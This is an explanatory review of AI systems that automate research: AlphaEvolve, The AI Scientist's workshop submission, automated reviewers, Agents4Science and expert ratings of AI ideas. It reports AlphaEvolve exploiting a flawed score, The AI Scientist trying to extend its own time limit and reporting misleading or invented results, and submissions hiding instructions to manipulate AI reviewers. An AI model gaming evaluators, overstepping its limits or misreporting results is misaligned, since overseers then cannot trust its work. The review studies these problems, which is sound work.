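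The score also has to be free of loopholes. One problem was to find the smallest possible density of triangles in a network of points joined by edges, for any given density of edges. Plotting the answers gives a curve. The team asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, marked each on the plot, joined neighbouring marks with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But parts of the true curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve, through combinations of densities that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its networks to cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and its score was better than the theoretical best.

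The team fixed this by using known limits on how fast the curve can rise. From each mark they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and measured the area below all the lines. That area always contains everything under the true curve, so no arrangement of networks can beat the optimum. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. The researchers noticed the error because they already knew the right answer. On an open problem, they could have mistaken the flawed result for a discovery. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a further safeguard, in which a second agent reviews programs and rejects any that exploit the evaluator.

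Some evidence suggests that the variety itself helps. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system of this type, reports that the system needed MAP-Elites to beat AlphaEvolve's results. Moving programs between islands also helped, but moving them too often made the populations more alike and worsened the results. Georgiev and colleagues found that occasionally using a cheaper, weaker language model could beat using only the strongest ones, perhaps because its different suggestions added variety. Still, no single design is best for every problem, according to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*.

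### How varied are the ideas of language models?

A varied archive can only preserve ideas that the language model proposes. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology, using five language models and five prompting methods. One method came from The AI Scientist, a system that also writes papers. The models started from five related papers for each idea and had instructions to produce something novel, in one case something "unlike anything seen before".

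To measure variety, Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average distance between ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less varied. They were less varied in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did not help. Its ideas were about 11% less varied than the matching human papers.

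The AI ideas also stayed closer to their five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This comparison is less fair because a human paper may cite another only in passing while studying something else, which would make it more distant but not more original. The prompting method without a literature search stayed closest to the starting papers, so some of the gap reflects what the models had read.

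Only 10.5% of the AI ideas included a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, while 90.4% included a method that was missing from them. Being absent from five papers is a much weaker test of novelty than being absent from the literature. Still, the difference suggests that the models mostly proposed other ways to answer questions they had been given. New questions were much more common in business and sociology than in the natural sciences.

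Asking several models for hypotheses, instead of asking one model repeatedly, adds only a little variety. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, had 12 models from four companies propose hypotheses that would extend 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology. On the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. They also used a measure that counts ten identical hypotheses as one and ten unrelated ones as ten. Ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6.

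Bisht and colleagues suspect that the models converge because of post-training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer and so pulls models toward consensus. Their experiment fits that explanation but does not test it, and models might also converge because they were trained on the same literature. The study also compared the models only with one another, and ten scientists asked to extend the same paper might overlap a good deal as well.

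*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) reports that letting models search the literature made their ideas clearer, more specific and more feasible, and reduced the differences between models in how varied their ideas were. Searching did not change how original the ideas were, and it helped strong models but hurt weak ones. However, an AI judge gave the scores, and it agreed with people least on originality.

### Does more variety give better results?

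In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 attempts at the Kaggle contests in MLE-bench. For each agent, they recorded which types of machine learning model it planned to use in its first few ideas and calculated the entropy of those types, as Wen and colleagues did for Anthropic's agents. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. But those agents also ran on stronger language models, so this correlation cannot show that variety caused the success.

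The researchers therefore ran an experiment that kept the language model the same but changed the agents' instructions. Agents were normally told to vary their ideas, but in the other condition they were told to produce similar ones. Across 22 contests, asking for similar ideas lowered the share of attempts that won a medal by 6.9 percentage points for one agent design and 8.4 for another.

About half of the loss came from just two contests, both on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the language model T5, failed to get it working and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but had other approaches to try. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having alternatives when an agent could not carry out an idea, and this benefit may shrink as agents become better programmers. The experiment also only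 reduced variety below its usual level, so it did not show whether increasing variety would help. That question is more useful to anyone designing an agent, and Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers had different findings on it.

*FML-bench* (2025) found a similar limit. When different agent designs used the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When one design used different language models, breadth of exploration did not determine which model did best, because reasoning and programming ability also mattered.

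## Machine-written papers sent to peer review

An archive can keep an agent's ideas varied, but someone still has to decide which results are worth publishing. Scientists usually use peer review for this, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, built The AI Scientist, which writes whole papers. Publication in *Nature* came a year and a half after the system's first release. Largely the same group wrote all the reports on it, with the authors listed in different orders.

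### From an idea to a finished paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described the first version in *The AI Scientist*. A person starts it off with a template, a small working program such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. The rest is automatic:

1. A language model proposes changes to the program, with a plan for testing each one and its own ratings of how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. It can see an archive of earlier ideas, a technique borrowed from research on open-endedness.
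2. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds and discards any idea that looks too similar to published work.
3. A coding assistant edits the program and runs up to five experiments in turn, taking notes on each. If the code crashes, the assistant gets up to four attempts to repair it.
4. The assistant fills in a blank conference paper section by section from its notes, and searches the database again for work to cite.
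5. Another model reviews the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

A machine-written paper cost about $15 to produce, but many ideas never led to a finished paper. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of four language models tried, 154 ideas on three topics led to 81 finished papers, according to the supplement to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Some of the papers were misleading, including one that described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". In language modelling experiments, the system sometimes let information about upcoming text leak to the model, which made its predictions look far better than they were. When experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of speeding up its code.

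*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which needs only a broad theme. The system searches the literature while drafting a proposal, writes its code from scratch and organises its experiments as a tree. Each node is a complete experiment, with code, results and plots. A new node either repairs a parent that crashed or tries to improve on one that worked, and a language model picks which working nodes to extend.

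The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change parts of a method to see which ones matter. The best node from each stage starts the next. For the papers it sent to reviewers, the team allowed up to 57 nodes across the four stages, with at most an hour per node.

### The workshop trial

The team tested this version at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine learning conference. The workshop is for papers on ideas that should have worked but did not. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the 43 papers the workshop received. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

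One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had settled on rules for such work. The other two scored too low to be accepted. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported the trial in *Nature*, in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They note that the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. They judged one of the papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the conference.

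The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. The experiments tested whether a neural network handles new combinations of familiar symbols better if training penalises large changes from one symbol's representation to the next. The penalty did not help and sometimes made results worse. The system's original plan included translation and other real tasks, but the experiments used only made-up arithmetic expressions.

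The team checked the paper and found that it credited a 2016 textbook with inventing a type of network that dates from 1997. It also misstated what one of its graphs showed and was unclear about what the penalty applied to. In the code, the penalty acted on the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each symbol before the network processes it. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, the network's internal memory.

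The worst flaw was that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, because the program had drawn expressions for both at random without checking for duplicates. This weakens the paper's main conclusion. Suppose a network gets every repeated expression right, and the penalty raises its accuracy on new ones from 60% to 70%. The overall score would rise only from 82.8% to 87.1%, so it would show less than half of the improvement. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap, and a reviewer who read only the paper would have had little chance of finding it.

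### What one acceptance shows

If the number of submissions isn't reported, an accepted paper shows only that the system can succeed. If each of a system's papers has a 2% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 100 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted. When the company announces only the acceptance, readers can't tell its system from one whose papers usually pass.

The 2025 report on The AI Scientist acknowledged this limit. Yamada and colleagues wrote that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, and left the success rate for later. They mentioned about 40 ideas. The counts they published in 2026 are higher:

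| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on representations (accepted) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Mislabelled training data | 25, shared with the previous paper | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

People chose the three submitted papers from 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 drafts. If none of the other 34 drafts would have passed, the success rate per draft was 1 in 37, or about 3%. If they were as good as the three submitted, it was 1 in 3. Even for papers picked this way, three results are consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

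The selection was less harmful than the private testing on Chatbot Arena. The team chose the papers without seeing any workshop scores and then reported all three outcomes, so it could not pick out lucky scores from dozens of reviews. But people did part of the work by checking whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code did what the paper described and whether the draft was presentable. Yamada and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, only at greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find them. If that job had fallen to the workshop's volunteers, they would have written 111 reviews of the system's drafts, at three per paper, instead of nine.

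Other teams' acceptances involved more human work. Yamada and colleagues write that people drafted and edited parts of the papers from a rival system, Carl, and steered the experiments of another, Zochi. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that a conference on artificial life accepted the only paper the team submitted. The researchers had checked and edited it thoroughly, and they describe the system as their tool. Because they submitted only one paper, they did not get lucky by submitting many, but the acceptance is evidence about the researchers as much as about the system.

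### An independent test

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the AI Scientist themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it for ways to reduce recommender systems' energy use. They gave it a simple program, a small set of film ratings and two ideas of their own, and the system added ten more ideas.

The system labelled all 12 ideas as new, although several were well known. One was micro-batching, an established way of training on small groups of examples. Another, which the researchers had supplied, was e-fold cross-validation, a way to estimate a model's accuracy with less computation. The database it searched contained papers using that exact name. Beel and colleagues blame the errors on the system's reliance on matching keywords.

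Coding errors kept five of the 12 experiments from running. In the e-fold experiment, which was meant to compare four settings, the system used the same one throughout. It also never reran the older method for comparison. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were nonetheless impressed that each paper cost $6 and took about three and a half hours of human effort.

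These failure rates come from one topic, one dataset and a language model from May 2024, and the second version replaced the whole experimental stage. The novelty problem remains, and Yamada and colleagues accept that the system can still write a paper on an idea without noticing that somebody has already explored it. They also found that the system had proposed one idea before a human team published a very similar one in a physics journal, though the human team carried it out better.

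### How good is the automated reviewer?

Beel and colleagues also gave the system's reviewer ten papers written by people, five that human reviewers had accepted and five that they had rejected. It rejected nine and accepted one, which the human reviewers had rejected. This is consistent with an earlier test on 500 ICLR papers, in which Lu and colleagues found that the same kind of reviewer rejected 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted. It did better when they disregarded its accept-or-reject decisions and accepted every paper it scored 6 or higher.

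An automated reviewer's performance is usually measured by balanced accuracy, the average of how often it accepts papers that a conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Guessing scores 50%. The 2024 reviewer scored 65%. A later one, which combines five reviews into a single decision, scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training.

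Lu and colleagues call this comparable to human reviewers, for whom they give a figure of 66%. It comes from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Leaving out papers that authors withdrew, the first committee accepted 206 and the second accepted 99 of those. The first rejected 558, and the second rejected 462 of those. Treating the first committee as correct gives

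$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{99}{206}+\frac{462}{558}\right) \approx 65.4\%$$

and treating the second as correct gives 66.0%. The human baseline is therefore one committee's success at predicting another's decision, which is not very high. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment, report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected. A similar experiment in 2014 had the same result, which *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) traces to the subjectivity of reviewers' judgments.

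A program can match that baseline without judging papers as people do. For example, it might favor polished writing, which could be a fair guide to quality in human papers but a poor one in machine-written papers. The comparison may also have been a little easy, because the accepted papers in the ICLR data were final versions, revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions.

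The similar averages also conceal different mistakes:

| | Accepts papers the conference accepted | Accepts papers the conference rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% |

Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers, of which 50 deserve to be published, and these rates carry over. The automated reviewer would accept about 42 of the good papers and 494 of the others. A human committee would accept about 24 of the good papers and 160 of the others, so neither filters well when most submissions are bad.

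Lu and colleagues also report that the reviewer beats humans on the F1 score, 0.67 to 0.49 on the 2025 papers. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it tends to be higher when more papers are acceptable. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 papers in the test, against 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. A program that accepted everything would score 0.61 on the ICLR papers, so this comparison is weak evidence of the reviewer's skill.

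The reviewer rejected all three workshop papers under its usual instructions. When the team adjusted the instructions to a workshop's standards, the reviewer accepted only the paper that people had liked, but picking one paper at random would have given the same result a third of the time. Other automated reviewers seem more lenient than people. *MLReplicate* (2026) put 37 machine-written papers through the automated review of a conference on AI scientists, which accepted ten. Human experts who then read those ten were much more critical. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a different automated reviewer favoured 76% of the human papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 52% of those ICLR had rejected. It favoured 41% of the papers that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and 13% of those by OpenAI's Codex.

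### A conference for AI authors

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University and Together AI held Agents4Science, a conference that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Of 315 submissions, 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed each of these, human experts read the 79 with the best average scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

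Authors had to state how much of each stage of the work AI had done. Papers that were at least 95% AI at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the better papers had more human involvement. That is about 59 submissions and seven acceptances, so roughly 12% of these papers were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system wrote one of the accepted papers, reports that five of the accepted papers were fully AI-generated. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage were accepted at about the same rate as others, making up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances.

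An automated check found at least one suspicious reference, with no match on the web, in 56% of the complete submissions. The AI reviewers caught some real errors, such as a statistic that differed between the text and a table, but they disagreed widely about quality. On a scale from 1 to 6, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had shown only their positive results. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the number of good papers the models missed is unknown.

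### Acceptance as a target

Two of the Agents4Science submissions contained instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. The organisers detected both and accepted neither, but the attempts show how quickly acceptance can become a goal in itself. Developers could also optimise for acceptance without cheating. Lu and colleagues use their automated reviewer's scores as evidence that The AI Scientist improves with newer language models and more computing. If they also chose their designs by those scores, they would be optimising for the approval of a reviewer that has access to the paper but not the code.

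*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that someone could raise genuine papers' chances of acceptance by submitting machine-written ones, even if reviewers reject all the machine-written papers. This works if conferences accept a steady share of submissions. Suppose a conference accepts 20% of 5,000 papers, and someone adds 1,000 plausible fakes that reviewers all reject. If the conference still accepts 20% of submissions, it accepts 1,200 papers, and the genuine papers' chances rise from 20% to 24%.

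More submissions also put pressure on conferences to automate reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses after a trial at AAAI's 2026 conference and found that respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that today's systems should not write reviews at all, because nobody has tested them rigorously enough and acceptance can change a career. The survey results don't resolve this disagreement, because a review can help an author and still be a poor basis for a decision.

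The case for human review is that it covers more of science than any other test, since reviewers can assess a paper on any topic. It also has no answer key to leak. Lu and colleagues call it perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of their system. Carrying out an idea to see whether it works, or having the original researchers grade an agent's answer, can reveal more, but each takes more work and suits fewer questions. Arbitrary individual decisions also matter less in a large trial. With 100 submissions, an acceptance rate near 30% would have a standard error of less than five percentage points.

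A large trial would not remove mistakes that all reviewers tend to make, such as missing an overlap between training and test data that only the code reveals. Beel and colleagues propose that AI-written research come with complete logs of its prompts, code changes and abandoned runs, which a machine can record far more easily than a person can. Reviewers could then check the experiments themselves and see how many attempts came before the one submitted.

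## AI research ideas rated first and carried out afterwards

Anyone choosing which of an agent's thousands of ideas to test has to judge them without the results that reviewers of machine-written papers have. A group at Stanford University studied how well experts can judge research at that stage. They first had experts rate written ideas, then paid researchers to carry some of them out.

### The first round of ratings

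*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from people with ideas from an AI agent. All the ideas were for better ways to prompt, or instruct, a language model, and they covered seven topics such as mathematics, coding and social bias. Forty-nine language-processing researchers wrote one idea each and 79 served as reviewers. Twenty-four people did both, so the study had 104 participants.

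The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates, leaving about 200. It then ranked these in a five-round tournament, comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked ideas formed one group of 49. Chenglei Si, who led the study, picked a second group of 49 by hand from the agent's output, and 17 ideas were in both groups. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide where each came from. The reviewers scored them from 1 to 10.

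| Average score | Human ideas | Agent's top ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

In all three of the team's main analyses, the agent's lead in novelty was statistically significant but its lead in overall score was not.

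The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent's ideas were chosen through a tournament, which may not have helped much. When Si and colleagues used the same ranking method to separate the study's best-rated ideas from its worst-rated ones, it agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

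Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports different preferences among 6,749 scientists, mostly outside computing, who rated AI ideas based on their own papers. They cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own.

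### A hundred hours per idea

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or the agent had written it. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing who or what had written the ideas.

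| Average score | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless work does not explain the difference. For six AI ideas, but no human ones, the researchers replaced the proposed human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

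The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. In the first round, many assumed that the proposed method would work. One thought a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". In the second round, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked an important comparison.

The study shows that the AI ideas looked better as proposals than they did once carried out, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better. Human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. When they counted each review separately, the human lead was significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

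Luck may also explain part of the fall. The AI ideas in the second study started with unusually high scores for expected effectiveness, averaging 6.00 compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas started a little low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10. New reviewers would probably have scored both groups closer to their usual averages even without an experiment. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores did, and luck could account for up to about 0.8 of those points. On novelty, it could account for only about 0.1 of the 1.04-point difference.

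The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment cannot change whether somebody has already had the idea. Reviewers may have judged novelty differently once they had a full paper to read, on which they spent an average of 53 minutes instead of 32. If so, the first ratings partly measured how new an idea sounded. This explanation is more likely than new papers appearing between the two studies, which should have lowered the scores of human ideas too.

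These results come from prompting research and a language model from 2024, so they may not apply to other fields or newer models.

### Looking for the original

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that AI-written proposals resembled, rather than rate how new the proposals seemed. The experts scored 50 proposals for overlap from 1 to 5. A proposal got a 5 if its method matched earlier work step by step, and a 4 if it borrowed a significant part of its method from a few earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism, and asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

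The original authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) overlapped with their work. Including unconfirmed cases, the figure was 36%. The documents did not credit the earlier work.

"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal from the first Stanford study, estimates how far to trust a language model's answer. The model solves a problem several times and checks whether each pair of solutions supports each other. A program then links the solutions that agree in a graph and turns the strength of the links into a confidence score. For example, three solutions might use different methods to calculate that a train travelling at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours covers 150 miles. Because all three agree, the confidence score is high.

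Three blind reviewers each gave this proposal a 6 for novelty, which the form defined as "reasonably novel". One wrote that they "haven't seen (and couldn't find)" earlier work with exactly the same idea. Gupta and Pruthi matched it step by step to a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, who had also built a graph of agreement between a model's answers and used it to measure uncertainty.

The reviewers knew the field well enough to name several related methods that check whether a model's answers are consistent, but they missed the closest one. The proposal's vocabulary made that method harder to find, since a search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to find a paper that never uses the term. No search can prove that an idea is new, because it may have missed the one paper that shows the idea is old. If three reviewers each independently have a 30% chance of finding that paper, all three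 will miss it about a third of the time, and the idea will look new.

Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that experts who set out to find overlap may see too much of it. Asking the earlier authors helps, though they have an interest in receiving credit. The word "plagiarism" suggests copying, but a language model might have reinvented the method. Whether it copied or reinvented the method matters for credit, as in recent priority disputes in mathematics and biology, but the idea is not new in either case.

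Automated checks also did poorly. Ordinary plagiarism software looks for shared wording, so it is poorly suited to proposals like these, which shared methods. A language model can compare methods, but only if a search first finds the right paper, and Gupta and Pruthi identified that search as the main point of failure. The AI Scientist's keyword-based novelty check had the same weakness.

Language models may also rate research as more original because its author says it is. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 journal articles. ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts that contained phrases claiming novelty, and in most fields the difference was largest for originality. Some of those articles may have been more original, so the study does not show that the phrases raised the scores.

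### Checking the method before the experiment

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spot a flawed method before anyone runs the experiment. They call a proposal sound if its planned experiments can properly test its hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false or already known.

The team built the benchmark from 35,209 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, whose reviewers score soundness separately from overall quality. A paper counted as sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4, and as unsound if it was 2 or lower. The team dropped papers with scores in between and those whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. A language model then extracted each remaining paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results, and other models checked the extracts against the original. This produced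 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

Ho and colleagues asked 12 models to judge each proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly rigorous. The table shows how many proposals of each kind the models approved.

| Model | Standard: unsound | Standard: sound | Strict: unsound | Strict: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
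| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling good plans from bad ones. The gap between their approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one. If a fifth of an agent's proposals were sound, filtering with the standard prompt would raise that share to only 24%, and filtering with the strict prompt would raise it to 31%. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its gap grew from 25 points to 39.

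Unlike the models, the ICLR reviewers had seen each paper's results. To make a fairer comparison, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

The experts' judgments also give a rough human baseline. The published percentages imply that they approved 58% of the proposals that ICLR reviewers, who had seen the full papers, had found sound and 8% of those the reviewers had found unsound, a gap of 50 percentage points. On the same proposals with the standard prompt, the models' average gap was 18 points and the best model's was 38. Since the experts rejected the rest of the sound proposals, even specialists are limited in how well they can judge research from a plan alone.

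The models did notice glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measurements in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. It had more trouble with subtler flaws. One proposal compared GPT-3 with FreeLM, a small language model meant to handle many tasks without being adapted to each one. The comparison was unfair because FreeLM's training data included examples from the tasks in the test, or from similar ones. GPT-5.4 raised concerns about fairness but still approved the plan.

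Ho and colleagues suspect that familiar datasets and a long list of comparisons count for more in a model's ratings than the faults it has already identified. Their standard prompt may have contributed to this, because it described a high rating as a "strong scientific contribution", which mixes soundness with importance.

### One proposal in three versions

A proposal can be sound without being novel. The idea behind the resonance proposal was already known, but it was testable. The plan was to compare the confidence scores with the correct answers on three public datasets. If the method worked, answers with 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time, and the result could have gone against the hypothesis. One reviewer pointed out that the plan left out strong, simple baselines, such as asking the model how confident it is, but adding them would be easy and would make the proposal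 sound.

Suppose the agent had instead proposed that resonance measures how deeply a model understands a question, and planned to test this by asking the model how well it understood. The proposal might be new, but it would be unsound, because a model that is confidently wrong could give several matching solutions and also report that it understood perfectly. The experiment would then appear to support the hypothesis even if it was false.

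A third version could test whether the method fails when all the solutions contain the same mistake. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Five solutions that all gave 10 cents would receive a high confidence score because they agree. An experiment could compare the scores on trick questions like this with those on ordinary questions of similar difficulty. The plan is sound, but only a literature search could show whether it is new.

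Rigor also does not seem to guarantee novelty in finished work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced research that was rigorous but less novel than people's.

### What each judgment requires

Judging an idea's novelty requires searching for papers that do the same thing, whatever they call it. It helps to first replace invented terms with plain descriptions, so that "resonance graph" becomes "graph of agreement between a model's answers". It also helps to ask a specialist for a matching paper instead of a novelty score.

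To judge whether an experiment is sound, someone who understands the methods has to ask whether its results could count against the hypothesis and whether its comparisons are fair. They can often answer both questions from a written plan, but some flaws appear only in the code, like the duplicated test data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper.

Finding out whether an idea works usually takes an experiment, which is expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, carrying out an average idea cost about $2,660 before computing costs, compared with $25 for a review in the first study. A cheaper option is to train a model to evaluate ideas. Evans reports that a fairly small model trained on scientists' ratings was nearly as consistent as human peer reviewers. But such a model predicts what people think of an idea on paper, which in the Stanford studies was a poor guide to how the project turned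 out. Si and colleagues suggest training on the results of completed experiments instead.

AI agents could also run the experiments. Si and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found that their agent could write code that ran, but that it often skipped or changed steps in the method it was supposed to test.

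## Testing agents on open research questions

By mid-2026, AI agents could run experiments for days without help, so researchers could give them a whole question to answer instead of a single idea to carry out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders know the problem far better than most blind peer reviewers would. Unlike Anthropic's automated researchers, the agent has no score to raise, so it has to work out what would count as an answer.

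The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, credit for graphics cards, its own virtual computer and web access. It could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. People stepped in three times, to patch a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

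### Steering a model's personality

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled through its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If someone trains a model on cheerful text and subtracts the old weights from the new ones, the difference is a direction in which the weights can be moved to make the model more cheerful. The agent had to find such directions, work out whether they could be combined, and test whether they affected some behaviour it had not trained for.

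The agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured each one mainly by counting words from a list, which is close to circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words. The paper's main claim failed when the agent gave a rival method, activation steering, the same training budget. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, then worked just as well.

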